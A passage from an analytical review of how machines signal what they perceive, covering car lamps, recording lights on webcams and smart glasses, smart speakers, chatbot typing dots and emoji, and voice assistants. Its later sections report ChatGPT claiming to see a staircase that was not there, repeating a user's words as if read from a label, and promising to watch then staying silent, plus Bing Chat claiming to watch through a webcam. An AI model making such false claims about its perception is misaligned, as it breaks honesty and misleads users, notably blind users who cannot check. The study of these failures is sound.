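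A missing signal is also ambiguous. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a report by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who recorded more than a dozen occasions when Waymo cars drove past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. A pedestrian who sees no rectangles can't tell whether the car has failed to detect them or has detected them but won't stop. They should wait in either case, but if they are already in the road, assuming the car will brake is dangerous only if it has failed to detect them.

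Turquoise lamps convey the most modest of the four messages, that the car is driving itself. Rouchitsas and Alm cite research that favours turquoise because it is conspicuous and has no other meaning in traffic. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, recommended a blue-green lamp for this purpose in its document J3134. The International Organization for Standardization had published a technical report on visual signals from automated vehicles, ISO/TR 23049, in 2018. Both documents are guidance, which a carmaker can ignore unless a law or regulator adopts it. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps on cars with its automated driving system.

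In *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, an online study with 59 participants, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio found that marking a car's driving mode reduced confusion about whether it was driving itself. A conspicuous sensor on the car also helped, so the hardware itself can act as a perception cue.

It is harder to predict what people will infer from the driving mode. In a car-park test that Rouchitsas and Alm review, passers-by met a vehicle with a turquoise bar on its roof, and most said they felt safer with a manually driven car. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite another study in which some pedestrians had the opposite worry, that such a signal could make people trust the car too much and pay less attention. A turquoise lamp justifies neither reaction, because it does not show whether the car has detected the person looking at it.

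## Do people know when a machine is recording them?

Someone who is wrong about whether a machine is recording them may never find out, whereas a pedestrian who misreads a car's display usually does within seconds. Caine, Šabanović and Carter (2012), in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, tested what people do when they have something to hide from a machine. They asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to name someone who could be their caregiver, then prepare a surprise party for that person in a test house while the caregiver supposedly watched through a monitoring device.

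For six people, the device was a camera mounted high on the wall. Another six had a small wheeled robot with a webcam on top, which stayed in one spot. The last six had the same robot, but a research assistant used a remote control to make it follow them. Everyone phoned a guest, hung up a banner and accepted a flower delivery, among other tasks. Some covered the camera, moved to another room, kept the phone call vague or walked backwards to hide what they were carrying.

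Four of the six people with the wall camera took precautions (67%), compared with one of six for each robot (17%). Caine and colleagues had expected the moving robot to prompt the most precautions, because it was so obviously following people. They call the difference between the camera and the robots significant, but their p-value of .057 is just above the usual threshold of .05. It is also one-sided, which is hard to justify when they had predicted the opposite result. A two-sided test gives about .11. The groups were so small that if two fewer people with the camera had taken precautions, most of the difference would have disappeared.

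If the difference is real, it could mean that people know what a camera does but not what a robot does, though the interviews give little support for this. People compared the stationary robot to Skype or a remote television, and those with the moving robot noticed that it followed them.

People could also see where the robot was pointing. It was low on the floor, while the wall camera had a wide view from near the ceiling, and one person said of the robot that "it wasn't at the right place". People in the robot groups may have taken fewer precautions because they sensibly judged that they needed fewer. This explanation fits the stationary robot better than the one that followed people around. A few people in the robot groups said that the caregiver would probably not be watching just then, a reason unrelated to robots. With six people in a group, those people could have ended up in the robot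 groups by chance.

Movement may also have reassured people. After the session, they rated how comfortable they would be doing various things at home with the device present. Discomfort about having sex with a partner rose by 5 points with the camera and 4.7 with the stationary robot, but by only 0.5 with the moving one. Caine and colleagues suggest that people thought they could send the moving robot away. Sending it away would stop its camera from seeing them, but a robot with a microphone might still hear them from the next room.

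### What an indicator light is connected to

An indicator light is supposed to show when a camera or microphone is active, so that people don't have to guess. Its reliability depends on how the manufacturer has connected it. In one design, the light and the sensor share a power supply, so the sensor can't receive power unless the light does too. In the other, software switches on the sensor and the light with separate commands. It normally sends both, but a programming error or a deliberate choice can leave the sensor on and the light off.

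Only a shared power supply ties an indicator light to its sensor. A light that software controls shows only how a program has set it, as Pepper's eye colours do. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports that most webcam lights have a hardware connection to the camera but that software controls some of them. Many people wrongly believe that nobody can disable a webcam light without tampering with the hardware.

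Brocker and Checkoway (2014), in *iSeeYou*, showed that this belief was wrong for some older MacBooks and iMacs, which could record video with the light off. According to Technical.ly, the affected computers dated from before 2008 and had what Brocker and Checkoway called a "hardware interlock" between camera and light. A hardware connection is therefore enough only if it prevents the sensor from working without the light. The finding doesn't show that newer laptops have the same weakness, but owners can't tell whether theirs do by looking at the light.

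Even a light that shares the sensor's power shows only that the sensor is on, not whether the machine keeps the signal or sends it elsewhere. The light can also burn out, and it is of little use for a sensor that never switches off. A smart speaker, for example, has to listen constantly for the word that activates it, so a light wired to its microphone's power would always be on. Manufacturers of such devices have to connect the light to a later step in the software, and people need to know which one.

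### How often people notice the light

A reliable light is useful only if people notice it. Portnoff and colleagues told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk on a laptop, then filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop. The webcam recorded for ten seconds at a random moment during the computer task and again during the questionnaire, and a blue light beside the lens came on each time.

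| Measure of noticing | During the laptop task | During the paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or webcam when asked if anything unexpected had happened | 27 of 98 (28%) | 0 of 98 |
| Picked the light from a list of possible events | 44 of 98 (45%) | 5 of 98 (5%) |
| Looked into the camera during the recording | 46 of 94 (49%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |

There was no comparable footage with the light off, so some people may have looked into the camera by coincidence. But during the laptop task, 33 of the 46 people who looked did so immediately, and the rest did within four seconds. People seem to notice a light when it comes on, so someone who walks into a room after recording has started may be even less likely to notice it.

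People can also notice the light without understanding what it means. Of the 44 people who picked the light from the list, 20 did not also pick "the webcam began recording", though some may not have realised they could choose more than one answer. In a second experiment, with 81 people, a large red camera symbol flashing on the screen raised the share who noticed a signal during the laptop task from 41% to 93%, but did not increase the share who reported that the webcam had begun recording.

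Outside the laboratory, people can easily find an innocent explanation for an unexpected webcam light. In an online survey by Portnoff and colleagues, 19 of 492 people said their webcam light had come on when they weren't using the camera. All but one thought this was normal or the result of human error. The exception was a victim of malicious software that had turned on the webcam to frighten its owner into paying.

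Many people cover the lens instead of relying on the light. Do, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Webcam Cover*, put the share of Americans who do this at 59%, but 61.5% of the 200 users they surveyed sometimes forgot to put the cover back. A cover is a better cue than an unlit indicator light because anyone can see that it blocks the view. But it doesn't block the microphone, and people can use it only on their own devices.

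### Camera glasses

Bystanders can't cover the camera on someone else's glasses, so they have to rely on its light. Meta (2026) says a white light on the front of its glasses blinks whenever the wearer takes a photo or video for their gallery, and that the light has no off switch. Meta's product page describes the light more simply, as "signaling to others you're recording content".

The glasses also use their camera when the wearer asks the built-in AI assistant about something in view, such as a menu that needs translating. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary, a September 2026 report by Hamburg's data protection authority found that the light glows only dimly during such questions on the first generation of Ray-Ban models, and not at all on the second. *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?* (Knake, 2026) points out that Meta's own policy paper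 describes the light as off during AI functions, so this is not a malfunction.

The light therefore gives bystanders little information about where a picture goes, and can even mislead them. Gallery photos stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them, though the wearer may then post them anywhere. Material that the wearer shares with the AI assistant goes to Meta, and contractors sometimes review it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). Meta filters the material first, but people familiar with the work said that face blurring sometimes fails (eWeek, *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*). A lawsuit alleges that workers in Kenya saw people undressing and having sex. A stranger could therefore look at a picture of a bystander who saw no light, even though a picture taken with the light blinking might never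 leave the wearer's phone.

The light is also easy to miss when it does blink. The Hamburg authority found it hard to see outdoors and in sunshine, and concluded that only people close to the wearer and almost directly in front could regularly recognise it. Nicolaus (2026) notes in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the report doesn't give the distances and angles the authority tested.

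The Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October 2026, without naming the brands. Only one pair had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions (*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, 2026). All but one kept recording when the light was covered, although the manufacturers had said this should be impossible. One pair made a recording without the user noticing, so even the wearer may not know when the glasses are recording. All the AI features sent data to outside servers. In one case the traffic went to China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore.

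Neither authority is reported to have counted how many passers-by noticed a light. Fewer than half of Portnoff and colleagues' participants noticed the webcam light right in front of them. The light reaching the eye falls with the square of the distance, so someone three metres away receives only a twenty-fifth as much as at 60 centimetres. But people probably look at faces more than at webcams, and the light on Meta's glasses blinks during video. Blinking did not significantly help in a pilot test by Portnoff and colleagues, but their light blinked only once every two seconds.

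An invented example shows how little it should reassure a bystander to see no light. Suppose the camera on a pair of glasses is in use 20% of the time, half for the gallery with the light on and half for AI questions with the light off. Suppose also that a bystander notices a lit light 45% of the time, as people did at the laptop. The chance that the camera is in use when the bystander sees no light is then

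(0.10 + 0.10 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.45) = 0.155 / 0.955 ≈ 16%.

Looking for the light and not seeing it reduces the risk only from 20% to 16%. If the light came on whenever the camera was on, the risk would fall to about 12%. If people also noticed the light every time, the risk would fall to zero.

Some wearers disable the recording light. OECD's *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance* (2025) records that an American hobbyist was selling a modification that disabled it. Meta's second-generation glasses switch off the camera if they detect that something is blocking the light, and in July 2026 Meta announced that they would also switch it off if someone had damaged the light. Schenck's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) reports that in August Meta began to fix a gap in the check for blocking. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible…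 particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* confirms that the fix worked in testing.

These checks make the light harder to defeat, but they don't help when people fail to notice a working light or when AI functions leave it off. *Why smart glasses threaten privacy of women and children* (Hummel, 2026) describes online videos of people who say they didn't know someone was filming them. Nicolaus mentions two such cases in Germany, both involving women, one at Munich's Oktoberfest. It isn't clear whether the lights in these cases were disabled, invisible or unnoticed.

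Regulators disagree about whether the light is enough warning. CNIL, France's data protection authority, says in *Smart glasses* that such lights are insufficient because their range is limited and they are absent during some uses. The European Data Protection Board has asked for bright lights, sounds or voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which can ban disguised recording devices, sees no grounds to ban Meta's glasses because it considers the light sufficient. The human rights organisation HateAid disagrees and has filed a criminal complaint over the sale of the glasses, which it announced in *Big Brother is watching* (2026).

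The agency told Knake that it had not physically inspected the second-generation glasses and had no assessment of the AI functions to share. Its position is reasonable for video shot at close range in the shade, but it does not address cases where the light is off by design.

Those cases may become more common. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta was testing glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask the AI about what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off, although the plans could change. Meta reportedly would not store the raw recordings or photos. But if the light stays off because the pictures aren't kept, people who take that to mean the camera is off will be mistaken.

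### Speakers, vacuum cleaners, home robots and toys

Smart speakers raise the same problem with sound. On Amazon's Echo, a ring of light turns blue when the speaker detects its activation word, and red when the owner has switched off the microphone. When the ring is dark, the microphone is normally on so that the speaker can detect the word. A visitor would therefore be wrong to think that a dark ring means the speaker can't hear, though it usually does mean that the speaker isn't sending audio to Amazon.

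The blue light on an Amazon Echo doesn't show who may hear the recording. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employees and contractors listened to some recordings to improve the software. In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that let owners of some Echo models stop their voice recordings from being sent to its servers.

A robot vacuum cleaner has no face, and its movement suggests only that it is cleaning, but some models navigate with a camera. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review described pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had taken inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. The pictures had gone to a company that labelled images for training software, and some of its workers had shared them online. According to iRobot, the people in these homes had agreed to the recording, and the robots carried a label that said they were recording video. The label did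 not indicate who would see the video.

Some home robots let a person take over from a distance. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025. With the owner's permission, 1X staff can operate the robot remotely when it can't do a chore by itself. NEO has cameras in its eyes, so people are right to think it sees with them. But they can't tell from the eyes whether only software is processing the images or a stranger is looking at them too.

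A robot's movement doesn't necessarily reveal a remote operator either. In Caine and colleagues' experiment, the research assistant drove the moving robot, but one person who was with it said that "the motion attracts it every time", as if it had a motion detector.

Talking toys combine a friendly face with a microphone and an internet connection. In 2017, Germany's Federal Network Agency banned a doll called My Friend Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. The doll could transmit what a child said, and anyone nearby could connect to it over Bluetooth. A child might well expect a doll that answers questions to be listening, but its face gives no sign that the sound can leave the room. The same agency accepts Meta's glasses because they have a light that shows when they are recording.

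### Does a cute design lower people's guard?

Lacey and Caudwell (2017), in *Super cute home robots are coming*, argue that cuteness can distract people from what a home robot collects. They studied robots such as Jibo and Kuri and noticed that each lacked something its designers could have included, such as limbs or speech. They suggest that a robot that looks weak and needs help seems less powerful than its owner and is easier to accept as part of the family, even though it has cameras, voice control and an internet connection. They also cite the media scholar Luke Stark, who argues that people who feel warmly about a device are less aware of the data it holds and less uneasy about it.

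This argument could mean that people around a cute robot don't realise what it records, or that they realise it and don't mind. Only the first is a mistaken belief about what the robot perceives. Lacey and Caudwell's essay reports no experiment testing either possibility.

*People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010) reviews research in which humanlike interfaces instead made people feel watched. People disclosed less about themselves when a virtual person appeared on the screen, and some skipped sensitive questions. If faces generally have this effect, a robot with large eyes should make people more guarded than a plain box with the same camera.

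Calo also cites experiments in which pictures of eyes made people more generous or more likely to pay for their coffee. The result on generosity now looks doubtful, because Northover and colleagues found no such effect on average in two meta-analyses published in 2017. The findings on disclosure are more relevant, but they involve virtual people, who are not necessarily cute. Eyes might make people feel watched at first, and affection for the robot might later make them mind less, but testing this would require a study lasting weeks or months.

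Caine and colleagues found that people took fewer precautions around the robots, but this is weak evidence for the cuteness argument. Their robot was a wheeled platform with a webcam on top, and they didn't vary how cute it looked. Researchers could repeat the surprise party with the same camera and microphone in a cute body and a plain one, count precautions, and then ask people what the device had recorded. If people with the cute robot took fewer precautions but answered just as accurately, cuteness would have made them less concerned about being recorded, not less aware of it.

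## What do emoticons, typing dots and listening animations suggest about software?

A chatbot usually has no body, so its perception cues are words, symbols and animations on a screen, or a few lights on a speaker. Designers add some of these deliberately, such as the icon that shows a chatbot "typing". Others come from the language model. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?* that a model trained on text by people picks up their first-hand accounts of experience. A designer can quickly delete a misleading icon, but can't delete a line like "I see a staircase behind you" in the same way, because the model generates it instead of taking it from a script.

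| Cue | What usually triggers it | What a user may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | A script, or the model's choice of the next symbol | The software has noticed their mood |
| Typing dots | The software is preparing a reply, or a timer is running | Somebody is writing |
| "Thinking" label | The software is processing a request | It is weighing what they meant |
| Light that points at a speaker | The software has estimated where a sound came from | It has recognised them or understood them |
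| Animated face | The software is handling speech, or has detected something in it | It can see them |
| "I see", "I hear you" | The model generates the phrase | It has a picture or a sound to go on |

### Emoji

An emoji in a chatbot's reply doesn't depend on any sensor. In a scripted chatbot, someone wrote it into the reply in advance, and a language model produces it the way it produces words. It can still be weak evidence of understanding. If a user writes that their dog has died and gets a sad face back, the software has probably recognised bad news. But a script that adds a sad face whenever something has "died" would also send one to a user whose phone battery had died.

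Beattie, Edwards and Edwards (2020) compared messages containing emoji with messages in words alone, from either a human or a chatbot. Observers rated both senders as more socially attractive, more credible and better at communicating online when the messages contained emoji, and they rated the chatbot with emoji much like the human. The study originally included an emoticon condition, but the researchers dropped it at a reviewer's suggestion and report that this did not change the findings.

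None of these ratings measures what people think the chatbot can perceive. An observer can find a chatbot charming without forming a view on whether it has noticed someone's mood. The higher credibility might make people more willing to believe a chatbot that claims to see something, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Typing dots and artificial delays

When two people message each other, the dots appear because one of them is typing. A chatbot doesn't type, but if its dots appear while the program is working out a reply, they correctly indicate that the reply isn't ready. If they run on a timer after the reply is ready, they falsely suggest both that someone is typing and that the program still needs time.

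Timers make sense only for software that would otherwise answer at once. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) describe how the airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained that it replied too fast. Some designers use a fixed delay, and others make the delay depend on the length of the message. Of the earlier experiments that they review, one used 50 milliseconds per character and another used 70 words per minute. A 40-word reply of 240 characters would then take

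0.05 × 240 = 12 seconds, or (40 / 70) × 60 ≈ 34 seconds.

The two figures differ so much because they describe two imaginary typists, and neither depends on how long the computer needs. A user who spots a mistake in their question while the dots are moving may hurry to correct it before the chatbot finishes its reply, even though the reply has been ready for half a minute.

Chatbots built on large language models often need several seconds to produce a reply, so their typing dots may be accurate. Older chatbots may show the same dots without needing the time, and users can't tell the difference from the dots.

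Gnewuch and colleagues tested how delaying a chatbot's replies affected 202 people, mostly students, who asked it for a cheaper mobile phone plan. Everyone knew it was a chatbot. For 67 people it replied as fast as the network allowed, in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. For the other 135 it took 2.3 seconds on average, so about two seconds of the wait had no technical cause. Participants then rated the chatbot's social presence, the sense of warm, personal contact with someone, on a scale from 1 to 7.

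| Participants | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| All | 3.71 | 3.76 |

The delay raised social presence for novices and lowered it for experienced users, so it seems to have no effect when the two groups are combined. The result for experienced users is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.02 points to a drop of 0.01. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that novices expect a chatbot to take as long as a person, while experienced users have learned to expect an instant answer. That is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Both groups considered 2.3 seconds fairly fast, so the experiment can't show what a delay of 12 or 34 seconds would do.

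The same research group found a similar pattern for typing dots. In *The Chatbot is typing*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared two typing indicator designs online. In their preliminary results, the graphical indicator increased social presence, but only for novices.

Both experiments measured how personal the contact felt, but not whether people thought the chatbot had read their message more carefully or believed anyone was typing. Website studies cited in the 2022 paper come closer to this question, because they found that a delay can signal the effort that went into a recommendation. If a chatbot's delay works the same way, a timer could lead users to think the software had considered their case at length, but researchers would have to ask users to find out.

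### "Thinking" and "Searching for"

A "thinking" label is easier to justify if real events start and stop it. In Amazon's *AVS UX Attention System*, a set of design rules for companies that build Alexa into their products, the "Thinking" state begins when the customer has finished a request. It is meant to show that the microphone is no longer active and that an answer is coming. The cue marks a real event, but its name doesn't convey the most useful fact for the customer, which is that the device accepts no further speech in the meantime. People often add a detail while a friend is thinking, but Alexa won't pick up a detail added at this point.

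One signal can also have two causes. According to Amazon's *What Do the Lights on Your Echo Speaker Mean?*, the ring on an Echo speaker glimmers briefly when Alexa is processing a request, and may also do so when the speaker is receiving a software update. Someone who sees the glimmer during a private conversation could reasonably suspect that Alexa has overheard them.

Microsoft's Copilot assistant has used a more specific label. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the version built into the Edge browser to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Before answering, Copilot displayed lines such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". Participants most commonly thought of it as a search engine that ran a web search on their question and summarised the results, which is close to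 how it works.

The label may have taught them this, but there was no comparison group without it, and nearly all of them had already used other chatbots. None of the 20 asked Copilot how it produced its answers, so their ideas must have come from the interface, earlier experience or what they had heard elsewhere. A label that names the search is still more useful than "Thinking", because a user in New York who sees the software looking for restaurants in London's Soho can tell immediately what has gone wrong.

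The absence of a "Searching for" message can be informative too. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a programmer who thinks an assistant is looking up the official documentation when it has no web access. Web access differs between providers and versions. If the message appeared whenever the software searched and at no other time, the programmer could tell that this answer came from the model alone.

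A search label shows that the software has retrieved something, but not that it has understood it. When one of Seymour and colleagues' participants asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, it cited a site called Sage and Thyme, which teaches people how to talk to someone in distress. The participant realized this only after the interviewer asked what the site was about. Most participants took a citation as a reason not to check, although a citation can be wrong in the same way as the sentence it supports.

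Newer voice software can use one model to talk and another to work on harder questions. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Willison (2026), GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026, passes harder questions to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and can keep chatting until the result comes back. A remark such as "I'm still working on that" would be true of the system as a whole, but not of the model producing the voice. If the user adds a condition while waiting, a friendly reply shows that the first model received it, but not that the second one did.

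### Lights that follow a voice

On many Echo speakers, part of the blue ring turns cyan and points towards the person speaking, as Android Central's *What all the color rings mean on your Amazon Echo* explains. To do this, the software must estimate where the sound came from. The light, like a robot's head that turns towards a voice, is therefore good evidence that the device has detected a sound and roughly located its source, but not that it has understood the words.

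Amazon's *Light Indicators for Alexa+ on Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio* describes the blue lights on two speakers released in 2025. Each device has a pair of lights that pulse while Alexa is listening, more widely for louder speech. If the microphones failed, a pulse driven by the sound would stop and the user would know to stop talking, whereas a looping animation would keep moving. A cough would presumably widen the pulse as much as a word, so the pulse is evidence only that the device senses sound.

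A pulsing animation can accompany either the software's voice or the user's. ChatGPT's older voice mode filled the screen with an orb that pulsed as it talked, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new voice integration feels like the missing piece in AI chat* (2025). The new Echo speakers pulse for both voices, with lights at the sides for the user's and at the bottom for Alexa's. A user who doesn't know what the positions mean has to work out from the timing whose voice the light is responding to.

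Amazon's design rules also allow a device to display the text "Listening", but not "I'm listening" or any other text in the first person. Amazon doesn't give a reason with the rule, but its effect is that the text describes the device's state instead of sounding like a remark by a person. The three main states are still called Listening, Thinking and Speaking, which compares the device to a human.

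People may think of a listening device as a single listener, whatever cues it gives. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice devices, participants treated the device as a single being that received what they said. One participant said good morning and good night to it nearly every day and was afraid that it wouldn't work again if she unplugged it. But several companies' apps can run behind the same voice, with different recipients and different rules about the data. A light that accurately shows when the device is listening doesn't correct this mistake, because it looks the same whichever company receives the words.

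### An assistant with a face

In October 2025, Microsoft gave Copilot's voice mode an animated character called Mico. Windows Central (2025) describes it as an abstract blob that floats around the screen, changes shape and shows emotions. Mico is optional, but The Verge reports that it is on by default. Microsoft (2025) says that Mico "listens, reacts, and even changes colors" during a conversation. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft vice president, told The Verge that Mico's expression changes almost immediately when a user talks about something sad.

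If that is how it works, the expression shows that the software detected sadness in the user's words or tone of voice. Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify which. A user could find out by describing a sad event in a cheerful voice, then a cheerful event in a sad voice. Neither test would show that the software understands the story. A woman who says her grandmother's funeral turned into the best party of the year is telling a happy story, but software that reacted only to the word "funeral" would show a sad expression.

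Mico's face also suggests that it can see. Andreou describes it reacting to what people say, but if it looks sad just as a user's own face falls, the user may think it has seen them. Microsoft presents Copilot's ability to see browser tabs, which needs the user's permission, as a separate feature. It also separately describes Copilot Vision, which guides people through tasks in real time. Mico can therefore react the same way whether or not Copilot has anything to look at.

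A user could check whether Mico responds to facial expressions by sitting in silence and pulling a sad face, but few people will think of trying this. Researchers could give one group Copilot's voice with Mico's face and another group the voice alone, then ask both what Copilot had been able to see. Hietanen's and Broadbent's groups studied how much mind people attribute to robots with eyes or a face, so their results don't show whether Mico's face changes what people think Copilot can see.

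### "I see" and "I hear you"

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the humanlike wording of chatbots into 19 types, based on 395 chatbot replies from news stories, social media and research. Two types relate to perception. "Embodiment" includes claims to have a body or senses, such as a remark by Google's Bard about the fragrance of incense, and "intelligence" includes "I understand". Emoji appear under two other types, "emotions" and "deliberate language manipulation", which covers choices of style.

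The taxonomy lists wording that could make software seem human. It doesn't measure whether the wording fooled anyone, and it can't show how common such wording is, because DeVrio and colleagues looked for replies that somebody had called humanlike or harmful. Some users weren't fooled. When a companion chatbot suggested brunch, one asked how an AI could do that.

DeVrio and colleagues suspect that a claim is more believable if a machine could conceivably do what it describes. Microsoft's Bing Chat once claimed to have watched an event "through the webcam of the developer's laptop". Laptops do have webcams, so this is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's claim to have had brunch. Friend, a pendant with a microphone, produced the message "well at least we're outside!" A microphone might pick up wind or traffic, so the wearer can't easily tell whether the software detected outdoor sounds or guessed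 from the conversation.

In a text chat, almost everyone will take phrases such as "I see" and "I hear you" as figures of speech. Anthropic's Claude, for example, once wrote "I hear you, and I understand your skepticism" to a user who had no reason to think a microphone was on. But when an assistant has a camera and a microphone, the literal meaning becomes plausible, and a false claim to have seen something becomes easier to believe.

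Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed this with eight people who were blind or had low vision. The participants used ChatGPT's live video feature, which OpenAI released in December 2024, to read labels, find an umbrella and get around unfamiliar places. The feature often interpreted the video well. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it gave one man instructions for tilting a label to reduce the glare.

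At other times ChatGPT spoke as if it had perceived things that it hadn't. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when her camera was pointing forward and there was no staircase. It told another that the elevator should be behind a door, then explained that it had assumed this from typical building layouts. In a third case, it correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the user asked whether it was sure that they weren't peppermint citrus, it replied that the label "says peppermint citrus", repeating the user's words as if it had read them on the label.

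ChatGPT's promises to keep watching were also misleading. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another man suspected that it wasn't looking continuously. ChatGPT assured him that it could see the camera feed in real time and describe things as he moved. When it gave one description and then fell silent as he panned the camera, he said it was lying to him.

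ChatGPT was receiving live video, so "I can see the camera feed" was arguably true. But it spoke only when spoken to, while a person who can see and has promised to speak up will do so without being asked. The phrase overstated how closely ChatGPT was paying attention more than what it could sense. Participants adapted by asking repeatedly, and one woman asked 18 times whether ChatGPT could see the umbrella before it found the object.

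A two-hour session with eight people can't show how often users hold such beliefs, and six of the eight questioned whether ChatGPT could give live descriptions at all. But they were less able than sighted users to check its claims, and one said that the humanlike voice gave "that false sense of security". The app showed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the text vanished quickly and screen readers couldn't read it out.

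### Different senses in the same app

OpenAI has since changed the voice. Thurrott (2026) reports that the new one, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time, but that conversations with video or screen sharing still used the previous voice when GPT-Live launched in July.

| ChatGPT voice on a phone, July 2026 | Conversation | Live video or shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | Listens while it speaks | Not available |
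| Previous voice | Takes turns | Available |

"I can see that" could therefore be literally true with the previous voice if the camera was on, but it could not be true of the user's surroundings with GPT-Live. The new voice was better at listening, so a user who judged the software by its conversation would have expected GPT-Live to be the one that could see. An animation that shows the assistant speaking has also changed its meaning. On a device that takes turns, it means the software isn't waiting for the user to talk, whereas GPT-Live takes in whatever the user mutters while it speaks.

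Users can't reliably find out what an assistant perceives by asking it. While helping one of Chang and colleagues' participants describe his surroundings to a driver, ChatGPT said it could hear the sound. He asked whether it was really processing sound, and it answered, "I can't actually process sound." It had just responded to his voice, so the denial was at best incomplete. He wanted to know whether it could use the background noise. It may not have been able to, but neither answer told him that. He would have learned more by ringing a bell without speaking, then asking what had made the noise.

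## Is a misleading cue a deception?

The man who panned his camera while ChatGPT stayed silent accused it of lying to him. ChatGPT's assurances had led him to believe something false. But probably no one at OpenAI wanted him to believe it, and people disagree about whether a language model can want anything. Whether his accusation was fair depends partly on whether deception requires intent.

### Does deception require an intention?

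Many philosophers assume that deception requires intent. Thomas Carson, for example, roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that the false belief is enough. On their view, deception has occurred if a robot's appearance and behaviour lead someone to believe that it understands or loves them, even if its makers only meant to entertain.

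Sharkey and Sharkey are answering Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who defended Paro, a furry robot seal used as therapy for older people. Sorell and Draper argued that Paro involves no deception, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that the manufacturer had no such intention, but they count it as deception that Paro gives some people the illusion that it can think or feel.

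Deception seems to occur in some cases even though nobody intends it. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith may deceive the listener, though the philosopher Sissela Bok would not call this a lie. Some lizards and birds feign death to escape predators, a behaviour that evolved. Some carers give baby dolls to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. Toymakers designed these dolls for children, but many of the patients come to think their doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed for it.

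The animal cases support a narrower conclusion than the one Sharkey and Sharkey draw. They quote a definition of animal deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Animals feign death only because it fools predators, so feigned death fits this definition. The doll doesn't fit it, because its face would look the same if it had never fooled anyone.

A robot's cues could resemble either case. Suppose a company tests ten eye animations and keeps the one that makes customers stay longest, without ever asking why it works. If it works because customers think the robot is watching them, the company has kept the animation for its misleading effect, although nobody intended to mislead. This is close to what the lizard does. An engineer who puts a robot's cameras in its forehead because they fit there is closer to the toymaker.

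Another of their animal examples is the viceroy butterfly, which they describe as an edible insect with the markings of the inedible monarch. Experiments published in 1991 suggested that birds dislike the taste of viceroys too, in which case the markings are an accurate warning. Whether the markings deceive therefore depends on how the butterfly tastes, which a bird can't tell by looking, just as a person can't tell by looking at a robot's eyes what the robot can see.

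Sorell and Draper object that defining deception without requiring intention sets the threshold too low. Such a definition would count every misunderstanding of a product as a deception. For example, a guest who mistakes a smoke detector for a camera has a false belief caused by the detector's shape, but few people would say that the manufacturer had deceived the guest.

Sharkey and Sharkey offer a partial answer. They don't think that every deception is wrong or that somebody is always to blame. They judge a deception by its likely impact on people and society, and they hold developers and sellers responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen. The maker of the smoke detector would then not be to blame. But "deception" would then no longer imply an accusation, although most people expect it to. It would help to count only the beliefs that a cue ordinarily produces, which would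 exclude the guest's odd mistake but include the common assumption that Pepper's ears are its microphones.

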